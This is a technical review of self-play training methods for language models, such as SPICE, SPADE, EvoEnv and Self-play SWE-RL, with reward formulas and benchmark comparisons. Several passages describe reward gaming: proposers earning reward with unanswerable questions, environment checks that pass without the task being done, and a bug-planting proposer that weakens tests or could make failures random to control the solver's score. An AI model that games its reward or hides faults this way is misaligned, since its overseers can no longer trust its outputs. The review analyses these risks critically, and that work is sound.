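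The questions are either multiple choice, with four options, or open questions with a short answer such as a number, an expression or a phrase. The solver makes eight attempts at each valid question. If p is the share that match the answer from the document, the proposer earns

reward = exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

An invalid question earns −0.1. The reward is highest when p is one half, where p(1 − p) is 0.25.

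One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer used it to write a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, the proposer wrote a problem about an alien moon, the same size as ours, that orbits at 374,000 kilometres and exactly covers a star as large as the Sun. The task is to find the distance to the star. The solver has to work out that the star is about 400 times as wide as the moon and therefore about 400 times as far away. The answer, 149.6 million kilometres, is the distance to the Sun in the passage.

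Documents protect against invented facts, but the labels can still be wrong because a document may contain an error or the proposer may misread it. The validity check covers only whether a question has the right format and the software can parse it, not whether the number taken from the passage answers the question. The risk of a wrong label probably grows as the questions move further from the text. In the alien-moon question, the exact calculation gives 149.7 million kilometres, which is close enough to the labelled answer only because the other options are far away.

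The solver never sees the document during training and learns only from a score for each answer. If a question depends on a fact that the solver doesn't know and can't work out, all eight attempts will probably fail and the solver will learn nothing. The reward therefore steers the proposer towards questions that the solver can sometimes answer by reasoning from what it knows.

### Three rewards compared

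The table applies each formula to the same shares. For R-Zero, this is the share of answers that match the most common one, and for the other two it is the success rate.

| Share of attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (cannot occur) | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

R-Zero and SPICE give the same reward for a problem that the solver nearly always fails as for one that it nearly always solves. Absolute Zero gives nine times as much for the harder problem, and PAPRIKA's selection rule favors it by the same ratio when rewards are 1 and 0. SPICE's reward varies much less than R-Zero's around a success rate of 50%. At 30%, SPICE gives 0.92 and R-Zero gives 0.60.

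That flatness is a drawback for multiple-choice questions. A solver that guesses blindly among four options is right about 25% of the time, and at that rate SPICE's formula gives the proposer a reward of 0.82. The proposer can therefore earn most of the maximum reward with an unanswerable question.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in SPICE with different rewards and compared its average scores on 11 benchmarks. The average was 44.9 with SPICE's own reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 41.4 with a simple rule that gave 1 for any mixture of successes and failures. They list 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, but the 11 benchmark scores behind that average are all identical to those from their rerun of the whole Absolute Zero system. That system also used different problems and no documents, so the 40.7 doesn't appear to isolate the effect of the reward.

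### How large SPICE's gains are

Liu and colleagues report average gains of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning, both in percentage points. Averaged over the four models they trained, scores rose from 33.4 to 42.4 on seven mathematics tests (9.0 points) and from 19.9 to 29.7 on four general tests (9.8 points). The relative gains are about 27% and 49%.

The next table gives the average over all 11 tests. Liu and colleagues reran R-Zero and Absolute Zero. They also trained solvers on questions that a fixed proposer, the much larger Qwen3-32B, wrote from the same documents.

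| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed larger proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Some of the improvement over the starting models comes from learning how to answer a test. OctoThinker-3B rose from 3.5 to 26.8 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions on which blind guessing would score about 25. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 72.6 to 92.7 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and this accounts for 2.7 of the 9.0 points gained in mathematics. But Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 87.8 on GSM8K before any training.

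R-Zero's gains also depend on the test conditions. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 37.4 to 55.5 in the R-Zero paper but only from 51.6 to 53.7 in Liu and colleagues' rerun. SPICE's lead over the other trained models is a better guide to what it adds, because they have all had a chance to learn the format. It leads the best of them by 1.9 to 3.5 points.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether both roles were improving. When they tested the solver from step 200 on questions from later proposers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they tested later solvers on questions from the step-200 proposer, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. The fall could partly reflect more faulty questions, since nobody reports how many of SPICE's labels were correct. The rise is better evidence of learning, at least on the kinds of question the step-200 proposer wrote.

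### SPICE without documents

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without the documents. Its score rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with them and to 40.7 without them, so the documents account for 3.2 of the 8.1 points gained, or about 40%. A web overview of *SPICE* calls the documents the decisive factor, which seems too strong because more than half of the gain remained without them.

The choice of documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0. This is good evidence that the proposer was using the documents.

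The evidence for mixing documents and question formats is weaker than it looks, because two of the paper's reported averages don't match its benchmark scores. It gives an overall average of 43.2 for mathematical documents alone and 43.7 for open questions alone, both below the full system's 44.9. But the benchmark scores listed for those two runs average 45.0 and 45.1. By those scores, mixing made the model's skills more even but did not raise its overall average.

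A fixed collection also limits what the proposer can ask about. The overview suggests connecting the proposer to a search engine so that it could write questions about events more recent than the model's training data. *WIST* goes partway by drawing its material from the open web. Across four models, it typically did better than self-play with either no outside material or a fixed collection of documents. Such systems still need questions whose answers a program can compare. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to remove that restriction by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver, so the method also depends on how reliable the judge is.

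## Can a model write whole interactive environments for its own training?

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE all generate problems with a single final answer. An agent acts over several turns, so a model that writes practice material for agents also has to write the program that responds to their actions. SPADE, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, trains one model both to write such programs and to act in them.

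### What the program has to do

The paper's small Wordle game has all the necessary parts. Its `reset` function picks a secret word from a list of four (spade, trace, lemon and graph), gives the agent six guesses, and prompts it to guess a five-letter word. The environment's state is the secret word and the number of guesses left.

The `step` function takes a guess, reduces the number of guesses left by one and returns five symbols. G means the right letter in the right place, Y means a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word, and a dash means neither. If the secret is "trace", the guess "graph" gets `-GG--`, "brake" gets `-GG-G`, and "trace" gets `GGGGG`, which ends the episode with a reward of 1. A sixth wrong guess ends the episode with a reward of 0.

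All of this has to be right. If the code mixed up G and Y, the game would still run without an error, but the agent would learn to misread its clues. If the code didn't reduce the count, a losing episode would never end. A single-answer problem has fewer places where such mistakes can occur.

In return, one program can supply many tasks, because each call to `reset` can start a different game. This example supplies only four. An agent that had learned the word list could always win within two guesses by starting with "graph", which gets a different reply for each secret. After that, it would learn nothing more from playing.

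### How SPADE makes a set of games

The model acts as the proposer or the solver depending on its prompt. In SPADE's main experiments, the proposer writes 24 games at a time, eight for each of three skills. SPADE picks the three skills in rotation from a list of six, which includes logical deduction, spatial reasoning and causal inference. The solver practises on each set for four training steps before the proposer writes a new one, and a full run has 400 steps.

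Each prompt to the proposer contains a document from a collection of 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science texts. As in SPICE, the documents supply material that the model might not produce by itself. For example, at the start of training, the proposer received a web post by someone who co-owned a car with their grandfather, who was almost 90, and turned it into a game about keeping the car after the grandfather died. Near the end, it turned a physics exercise about heating and expanding a gas into a simulated laboratory with controls and instruments.

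SPADE also keeps a memory of up to 200 earlier environments, labelled by skill and by how useful they seemed for training. The proposer sees some of the most useful ones and can write variations on them.

The data gate for games loads the code, calls `reset` and tries a few actions. If anything crashes, the proposer tries again, up to five times. About 85% of the main run's programs worked as written, and automatic repairs fixed common errors such as misplaced braces.

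A game can pass these checks and still be much simpler than it looks. The car game has 370 lines of code and hidden facts about a will, a threatening aunt and the terms of the loan. But the solver can always win in two actions, by asking the grandfather to transfer the title and then checking the title. The grandfather agrees no matter what is in the will. The proposer is told to write a game that takes a sequence of actions, but trying a few actions doesn't show how many the solver needs to win.

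### Measuring what a hint is worth

After the proposer writes a game, the same model reads the code in a separate call and writes a hint of a few sentences. It is instructed to give the key idea and the format of the answer, but not to reveal the exact answer. The solver never sees the code, so the hint can give it information it couldn't get by thinking harder.

The solver plays each game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. SPADE then calculates

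regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

where an episode's return is the reward it ends with. PAIRED measured regret with a second solver that had to be trained separately. SPADE saves that expense by giving the same solver a hint.

Regret is close to zero when the solver has mastered a game, because it wins with or without the hint, and zero when the game is impossible, because it loses both ways. Regret is high when the solver usually fails alone but succeeds with the hint, which suggests that it could learn to succeed alone. In one logged game, the hint narrowed the range of settings to search, and the average return rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

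However, regret is highest when the solver always wins with the hint and never wins without it. The solver trains only on its attempts without the hint, so if all of those fail equally, it learns nothing. This can happen, as in another logged game where a hint that gave away most of the method raised the average return from 0 to 1.

### The reward SPADE actually uses

SPADE therefore combines regret with a target for the solver's success rate without hints:

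proposer's reward = 0.6 × band score + 0.4 × regret score

The band score is 1 if the success rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it falls linearly to 0 at success rates of 0.15 and 0.85. The regret score is the regret divided by 0.15, limited to the range 0 to 1. The table applies these formulas to some invented cases in which every game ends in a win or a loss.

| Game | Success without hint | Success with hint | Band score | Regret score | Reward |
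|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winnable only with the hint | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show why neither regret nor the band is enough alone. Regret alone would give the maximum score to a game that the solver always loses without help, and the band alone would give it to guessing a coin toss, which can't be learned. Combining them ranks the learnable game first, but the coin toss still gets more than half of the maximum score.

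Chance also affects the regret score. With 16 plays of each kind and a true success rate of one half, the measured regret has a standard error of about 0.18, more than the 0.15 needed for full marks. Because the score can't go below zero, chance errors don't average out to zero, and a completely useless hint would earn about a third of the full regret score on average. Games that give partial credit may have less noise.

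For the two smaller models that Liu and colleagues trained, the average regret was below zero for long stretches, so the hints were either misleading the solver or making too little difference to measure. Those models still improved, possibly mostly because of the band score. The researchers also lowered that score's target by hand, to 0.2–0.4, late in the run of their smallest model.

The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, rewarding the proposer for regret produces a solver that plays every valid game as well as it can once the two roles reach equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing what it does. If any valid game still had positive regret, the proposer could earn more by writing only that game, so the roles would not be at equilibrium. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the solver to its best possible performance, and that the solver can learn to do equally well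 without it. It also leaves out the band score, so it is more useful for understanding the idea behind SPADE than for predicting what the deployed system will do.

### Results on reasoning tests

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models and compared SPADE with two kinds of training on fixed environments. In the first, each starting model wrote a fixed pool of environments before training. The second used RLVE, a collection of 400 human-written environments with adjustable difficulty. The scores are averages over eight tests.

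| Model | Before | Fixed pool written by the model | RLVE | SPADE | SPADE's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 | +8.1 |

Four of the eight tests are groups of program-generated puzzles from a collection called Reasoning Gym, and these resemble the training games most closely. The 30B model gained an average of 13.2 points on these four tests and 2.9 points on the other four, which cover competition mathematics, science and coding.

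SPADE beat RLVE by 5.3 points with the 30B model and by less than two points with each smaller model. The paper presents this as an advantage that grows with scale, but only the largest model shows a clear jump, and the models differ in more than size. For example, the 8B model reasons at length before answering, while the other two are ordinary instruct models. About one point of the 5.3 comes from RLVE lowering the 30B model's scores on the AIME mathematics competitions. The 30B result also comes from the checkpoint that scored best on these same eight tests, which inflates it slightly.

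SPADE also worked on Nemotron-30B, a model from another family, although the researchers tested that model only on Reasoning Gym. Its scores rose by 2.6 to 9.6 points in the four groups.

### Writing simulated workplaces

In a second set of experiments, the proposer wrote environments for practising with software tools. Each contains simulated tools, data that the tools can change, and three to five user instructions that arrive one at a time. In a banking example, the user asks the solver to list their accounts, check a balance, transfer $1,000, pay an invoice and block a lost card. After each tool call, a line of code checks whether the current instruction is complete. The solver earns a reward only if it completes every instruction.

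The data gate is stricter here. It tests the success checks on several starting states, and a language model looks for instructions that are impossible or already complete. Some faults still get through. In the banking example, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from the checking account, but the code checks only that the invoice was paid. The paper acknowledges this kind of error.

A customer-support environment from late in training has a worse fault. Its first instruction is to find all new high-priority tickets, and the code checks whether exactly two such tickets exist. Searching doesn't change the number of tickets, so the check gives the same result whether or not the agent searched.

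The trained models still improved on all three tool-use benchmarks. BFCL v4 multi-turn tests function calls over several user requests, τ²-bench simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, and ACEBench-Agent tests longer sequences of tool calls.

| Benchmark | Gain at 4B | Gain at 8B | Gain at 30B | 30B score after SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 multi-turn | +10.3 | +6.4 | +5.7 | 54.7 |
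| τ²-bench | +3.8 | +3.3 | +3.6 | 52.6 |
| ACEBench-Agent | +8.9 | +9.0 | +13.9 | 75.9 |

It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the proposer learning. Unlike the reasoning experiments, these experiments include no comparison with a fixed pool of environments, so practice with any simulated tools might have produced some of it. The researchers also designed the proposer's prompt around the kind of task in the benchmarks, although they didn't show the proposer any benchmark tasks.

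The paper reports that SPADE's 30B model leads rival systems on BFCL and ACEBench-Agent. Liu and colleagues took the rivals' scores from the rivals' own papers, so the comparison mixes different starting models, training budgets and test procedures, and it doesn't establish that SPADE's environments are better. The rival described in *Agent-World* (2026), for instance, was first trained to imitate 40,000 trajectories from one of ByteDance's Doubao models. Its 14B version scored 53.9 on BFCL, less than a point below SPADE's 30B model, and did better than that model on τ²-bench. Another rival, EnvScaler, scored 72.5 on ACEBench-Agent with an 8B model, compared with 69.0 for SPADE's 8B model.

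### Was it the hints?

Liu and colleagues also trained the 30B model with a cheaper reward for the proposer that needs no hints. It keeps a moving average of the solver's returns for each skill and rewards a game according to how far its average return is from that figure:

deviation = |average return on this game − moving average for the skill|

Before using this as a reward, SPADE subtracts the average deviation of all the games of that skill in the set.

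This is a strange way to look for learnable games. If the moving average is 0.5, a game that the solver always wins or always loses has a deviation of 0.5, while a game that it wins half the time has a deviation of 0. The formula then gives the highest scores to the games that produce no updates.

Even so, the model trained with this reward averaged 55.9 on the eight reasoning tests, up from 50.2 before training. SPADE's usual reward raised the average to 58.3, so this reward produced about 70% of the usual gain. This suggests that much of SPADE's improvement doesn't depend on judging difficulty precisely. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, suggest that the documents and the memory also matter.

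The remaining 2.4 points don't measure the value of hints alone, because the usual reward also includes the band score. The paper doesn't report a run with only the band score, which would have separated the two effects. The value of hints matters because the hinted games increase the number of games the solver has to play by a quarter.

### Code that the model can write but not carry out

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) described a related system, EvoEnv, three months before SPADE. EvoEnv also trains a single model as both proposer and solver. Its environments are simpler than SPADE's because the solver gives only one answer and the state never changes. Each environment is still a reusable program that can produce any number of problems, calculate or check their answers, and score the solver's response.

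EvoEnv relies on tasks that are easier to program than to do. A model may be able to write a correct sorting program but make mistakes when it sorts a long list without running code. Other tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, a program can pick some numbers, add them up and hide them among others, and the task is to find numbers that add up to that total. If the numbers are 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 and the total is 21, the answer 8 and 13 is easy to verify. A solution always exists because the program built the problem from one.

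EvoEnv starts with ten such environments supplied by people, including sorting, finding bridges in a network and packing a knapsack. The model sees examples from the pool and writes new ones. Its reward is highest for environments where the solver succeeds about 30% of the time, and it gets a bonus for environments unlike earlier ones. To estimate the success rate, EvoEnv draws eight problems from the environment and has the solver attempt each one once. This estimate can be misleading because an environment that produces some trivial problems and some impossible ones could look moderately difficult, even though the solver would get the same result every time it retried any one problem.

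EvoEnv's data gate is much stricter than SPADE's gate for games. The code has to produce the same problem from the same seed and different problems from different seeds, accept its own answer, and reject altered ones. The model then reviews the code three times, and EvoEnv discards the environment if any review finds a fault. These verdicts don't affect the proposer's reward, so training doesn't teach the model to write code that merely passes its own review.

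The reviews were necessary. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a sample of 79 environments that had passed every automatic check, it found bugs in 35 of them. A single review by their 4B model caught about a third of the faulty environments, while rejecting any environment that failed at least one of three reviews caught 88%. SPADE's games go through no such review before training, although a later check by a language model rated at least 97% of them well-posed. That check used a different standard and a larger proposer, so its result isn't directly comparable with the bug rate Shi and colleagues found.

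EvoEnv accepted 840 new environments over 100 training steps. In the run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the environments became harder, but its accuracy on 50 unseen RLVE environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%.

The next table compares average scores on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, applied here to a fixed set of about 17,000 mathematics problems.

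| Model | Before | DAPO | RLVE | R-Zero | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 47.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 73.2 |

The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the most interesting because the model was already strong, and both kinds of fixed training material made it worse. Shi and colleagues argue that fixed problems become too easy for such a model or stop matching what it needs. But in the SPADE experiments, RLVE raised the average score of the 8B model, which also reasons at length, by about four points. That average included many puzzles similar to RLVE's own, though the model's AIME scores also rose.

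EvoEnv's gain of 2.4 points is fairly small, and nearly half of it comes from two benchmarks that the researchers ran only once. The gain depended on both parts of the proposer's reward. It was about 0.5 points without the rewards for validity and difficulty, and about 0.6 without the novelty bonus, though these two figures leave out one of the eight benchmarks.

### Environments from a model that doesn't learn

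A developer can also have a strong model write thousands of environments once and then train a different model on them. This avoids the difficulty of training two roles together, but the environments don't change as the solver improves.

In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) used ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Thinking to turn programming exercises into tool-use tasks. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), calls this conversion "task-driven synthesis". One exercise asks for the number in a sorted list that is closest to a target. In the new version, the agent can't see the list. One tool returns the list's length and the target, another returns the number at a given position, and a third submits the answer. If the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20 and the target is 8, the agent might look up the third, first and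 second positions, find 9, 2 and 5, and then submit 9.

To check that an environment is solvable, Seed-1.6-Thinking writes ten programs that try to complete it using only the environment's tools, and at least one program must pass every test. Du and colleagues then kept tasks that needed between 10 and 256 tool calls and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved in at most one of four attempts. This left about 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 starting states. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, by 8.7 points, although the training tasks were programming exercises and τ-bench tests customer service.

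Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 build imitations of everyday software, starting from little more than a list of 100 popular websites. GPT-5 expanded the list to 1,000 scenarios. For each one, it wrote ten tasks, then a database, tools for using the database and code to check the results. The average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code, and generating 100 environments cost about $57.

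The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 526 of these environments. The 8B model's overall score on BFCL v3, an earlier version of the function-calling benchmark, rose from 53.8 to 65.9. Almost all of the improvement was on single-turn tasks, where the two main scores rose by 21 and 14 points. The multi-turn score rose by only about one point, which is surprising because the model was trained on multi-turn tasks. On τ²-bench, which involves long conversations, the model improved from 26.4 to 33.5.

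Wang and colleagues also trained the 8B model on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5, instead of code, simulating the environment, much as GPT-4o-mini answers the questions in PAPRIKA. The model scored 52.5 on BFCL v3, slightly below its score before training, and 31.3 on τ²-bench. This supports using code, which keeps track of earlier changes more reliably and doesn't need a call to a large model at every step.

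When two language models reviewed the code of 100 environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%, though the bugs made only 12–14% of the tasks impossible. Because of these bugs, the final reward comes from a GPT-5 judge that receives both the trajectory and the results of the checking code. When the reward came from the checking code alone, the 8B model scored 60.0 on BFCL v3, compared with 65.9 with the judge.

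Training the 4B model on only 10 environments made it much worse, while 100 improved it substantially and 526 improved it further. But the tasks didn't adapt to the models, and between 24% and 28% of them were never solved during training. Apart from some partial credit and penalties for badly formatted calls, the models could learn nothing from those attempts. A proposer trained with SPADE's reward would have earned little for writing such tasks unless a hint made them solvable.

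## What has self-generated training achieved for tool use, search and software engineering?

SPADE's models got better at calling software tools, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the learning proposer caused the improvement, or whether tasks prepared by people would have worked as well. Studies of several systems built for one kind of practical work come closer to answering these questions. Their papers report some gains in percentage points and others as relative percentages. A rise from 10% to 15% is five percentage points, or 50% in relative terms.

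### Writing a request and its correct tool call

In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model, a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. For each task, the proposer writes a user's request, a list of tools, and the tool call that would satisfy the request. Each prompt fixes the subject area, the type of conversation, and the number of tools and calls, because the proposer would otherwise keep writing the same few kinds of task. One early task had a one-sentence request and a single tool with two parameters. By the third round, the proposer was writing travel requests with five constraints. These required two tools with eleven parameters in total, and the flight had to arrive before the hotel check-in.

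No tool runs during training. Fixed rules check that the proposer's call names an available tool, fills in every required parameter and uses only values that appear in the request. The check on values catches invented details, but it also penalizes tasks in which the solver has to infer a value, such as the date of "next Friday". The proposer gets the full difficulty reward when between 25% and 75% of the solver's eight attempts match its call. The data gate then removes near-duplicates and tasks on which the solver doesn't consistently agree with the proposer. As in R-Zero, nothing outside the two copies confirms that the call is right.

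The table shows average scores on five tool-calling benchmarks.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 15.5 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 101% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.9 | 47.3 | 22.4 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.8 | 48.6 | 4.8 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.9 | 42.5 | 4.6 | 12% |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores and don't always match the averages printed in the paper. For the 1.5B model, the paper gives a final average of 47.84 and a relative gain of 92.5%.

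When Acikgoz and colleagues extended training from three rounds to five, the smaller models typically peaked around the third round and then levelled off or got slightly worse, while the 3B Qwen model kept improving. The researchers suggest that small models reach the limit of their knowledge sooner. The 3B model started close to where the 1.5B model finished, so much of the smaller model's large gain may have come from learning basic skills that the larger one already had.

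With an untrained proposer, the 1.5B model still reached 41.7, so roughly three-quarters of its gain didn't depend on training the proposer. Using the same weights for both roles lowered the final score much more, to 30.4. Acikgoz and colleagues think the two roles pull shared weights in conflicting directions, although SPADE and Absolute Zero improved with shared weights.

### Solving problems with a code interpreter

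In *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the solver can write Python code to help it reason, read the result and continue its answer. The proposer earns a bonus for problems on which the solver runs code. Otherwise, Agent0 works much like R-Zero, with labels chosen by a vote among the solver's answers.

The interpreter makes the arithmetic reliable, but it doesn't check whether the solver set up the calculation correctly. If the setup is wrong, the code will return a wrong answer that can still win the vote. Agent0 limits the effect of these errors by making smaller updates when the solver's answers vary more.

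The paper's headline gains for Qwen3-8B-Base, 18% in mathematics and 24% in general reasoning, are relative. In points, they are 9.0 (from 49.2 to 58.2) and 7.1. Part of the mathematics gain came from access to the interpreter, which raised the untrained model's score to 53.2. Training added the other 5.0 points, an improvement of about 9% over the untrained model with the interpreter.

The proposer learned to write problems that called for more code. The average number of tool calls per problem rose from 1.65 in the first round to 2.60 in the third, and the first-round solver's pass rate fell from 64% to 51% on the later problems. Without the bonus for tool use, the trained model scored 48.7 in mathematics, less than the untrained model with an interpreter. The paper doesn't explain why training on those problems would make the model worse.

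Agent0's benchmarks test mathematics, science and general knowledge, so its scores are weak evidence of performance on practical tasks such as making a booking or finding a document.

### Starting from the answer

In *Search Self-play* (2025), Lu, Wen and colleagues trained a single model both to write and to answer questions that require a search engine. As the proposer, the model receives an answer from a prepared list, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd". It searches for facts about that person and writes a question whose answer is the name. As the solver, it receives only the question and can search a stored copy of Wikipedia up to ten times.

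The facts in the question might be wrong or fit several people. To check, the same model tries to answer the question from the pages the proposer found, without searching. The data gate rejects the question if the model fails. It also rejects questions that contain the answer, are too short or were written without a search.

This check has a loophole. Given five biographies, the proposer could generate the question "Who was born earliest?" That is easy to answer with the five pages but impossible without them, because the question doesn't identify the people. Lu and colleagues therefore added four unrelated documents to the pages, which makes vague questions harder to answer during the check. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average on three benchmarks of general questions was 49.5 without the check, 58.5 with the proposer's pages alone and 60.0 with the added documents. On four benchmarks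 that require combining facts, the averages were 36.7, 38.2 and 41.6.

The proposer's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail. Unlike Absolute Zero's reward, it is highest for a question that the solver never gets right, although the gate makes such a question more likely to have an answer that can be found.

The next table gives averages over all seven benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
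|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 | 48.7 | 26.4 | 118% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 | 49.5 | 8.0 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7 | 46.3 | 9.6 | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 | 56.3 | 3.8 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8 | 56.9 | 2.1 | 4% |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 | 1.8 | 3% |

The two 7B Qwen2.5 models scored within a point of each other after training. Much of the base model's 26-point gain therefore probably came from learning to use the search tool and give an answer, which the instruct model could already do fairly well. Search-R1 had already been trained with reinforcement learning on search questions, so its smaller gain is also unsurprising.

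Training both roles mattered more here than in Tool-R0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached only 44.2 when the proposer stayed fixed. The solver soon answered about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions correctly, and its scores on unseen benchmarks rose and then fell. Training only the proposer left the average almost unchanged, at 41.7, but results on individual benchmarks varied widely. The score on Natural Questions, a set of fairly simple factual questions, rose from 44.2 to 52.4, so the model had apparently learned something about searching just by writing questions. Its score on Bamboogle, which requires combining facts, fell from 51.2 to 32.0.

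*SearchMaster* (2026) argues that the prepared list of answers restricts what the proposer can explore. It also argues that a low success rate doesn't show that a question needs a real search, since a solver can fail a question that takes only one lookup.

### One bug, from creation to repair

Software has a more reliable check because programs usually come with tests. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to plant bugs in real programs and to repair them. The model starts with a repository (a project's collection of code files) and the software needed to run it, already installed. It receives no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

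Suppose the repository is for an online shop. The proposer explores the files, finds 40 tests that pass, and writes a script to run them and another to sort the results into passes and failures. It then deletes two pieces of code from separate files, one that rejects expired coupons and one that waives postage on large orders. Three coupon tests and two postage tests now fail. Finally, it removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage, so that the bugs look like ones the original programmers never tested for.

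The data gate runs the tests to confirm each part of this. Enough tests must pass on the original program, enough of those must fail after the bug is added, and some of the failures must disappear when the proposer's changes to the tests are applied. The gate also checks that both damaged files contribute to the bug. It restores each file on its own in the broken program, first the coupon file and then the postage file, and at least one failing test must pass each time. If restoring either file fixes no tests, the gate rejects the bug.

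The solver receives the broken program and the weakened tests, but not the project's version history, which would contain the missing code. Its instructions are the changes needed to restore the tests. A restored test might require a $60 order to cost $60 when the customer enters an expired coupon. The solver reads the code, runs commands, writes the missing checks and submits its changes.

To check the repair, the system applies the solver's changes to a fresh copy of the broken program and restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing a test. The solver's reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. If it fixes the coupons but not the postage, it gets −1, and the half-repaired program becomes a new problem for the solver to attempt.

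The solver typically attempts each bug eight times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − 1.8s if s is between 0 and 1, and −0.8 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A bug that fails the validity check receives a reward of −1. The reward for a valid bug is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so both rewards favour tasks that are solved in about one of every four attempts.

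### What self-play added to bug fixing

Wei and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro, which has 731. The model had practised only from tests, while the benchmarks describe each problem in ordinary language, so it wasn't just learning the benchmarks' format.

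Rewarding the proposer for difficulty worked only slightly better than rewarding it just for passing the gate. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy success rate gives the proposer too little information about how to write a better bug.

The instructions for planting bugs had a clearer effect. When told only to plant a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and combining those bugs with ones made by undoing old changes to the project worked best. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play was worse than continuing to write new ones.

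The gate can't exclude every useless bug. A capable proposer could make a program fail at random and make the code too convoluted for the solver to find the cause. The proposer would then control the solver's success rate, and the solver would learn nothing. Wei and colleagues describe this as a theoretical risk and recommend grounding the proposer in varied, real code.

### Bugs that programmers would actually make

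A generated bug can fail a test without being one that a person would write. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied this problem with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and short Python programs. Their proposer can make any edit to a correct program, as long as the result runs and fails at least one test. In ordinary self-play, the solver kept getting better at fixing the proposer's bugs, but its success on bugs involving human work rose early in training and later fell.

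Anchored self-play adds 900 reference bugs in equal numbers from four sources: bugs written by people, faulty model-written programs that people had edited, and unedited mistakes by each of two models. The solver practises on some of these, and the proposer earns a bonus when its edits resemble them. An embedding model measures the resemblance by converting text into lists of numbers that can be compared.

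Choi and colleagues tested the solver on the same 127 programming tasks with bugs from each source. The figures are the percentages of bugs it fixed on the first attempt.

| Source of the bugs | Ordinary self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Model-written code edited by people | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.7 | 21.3 |
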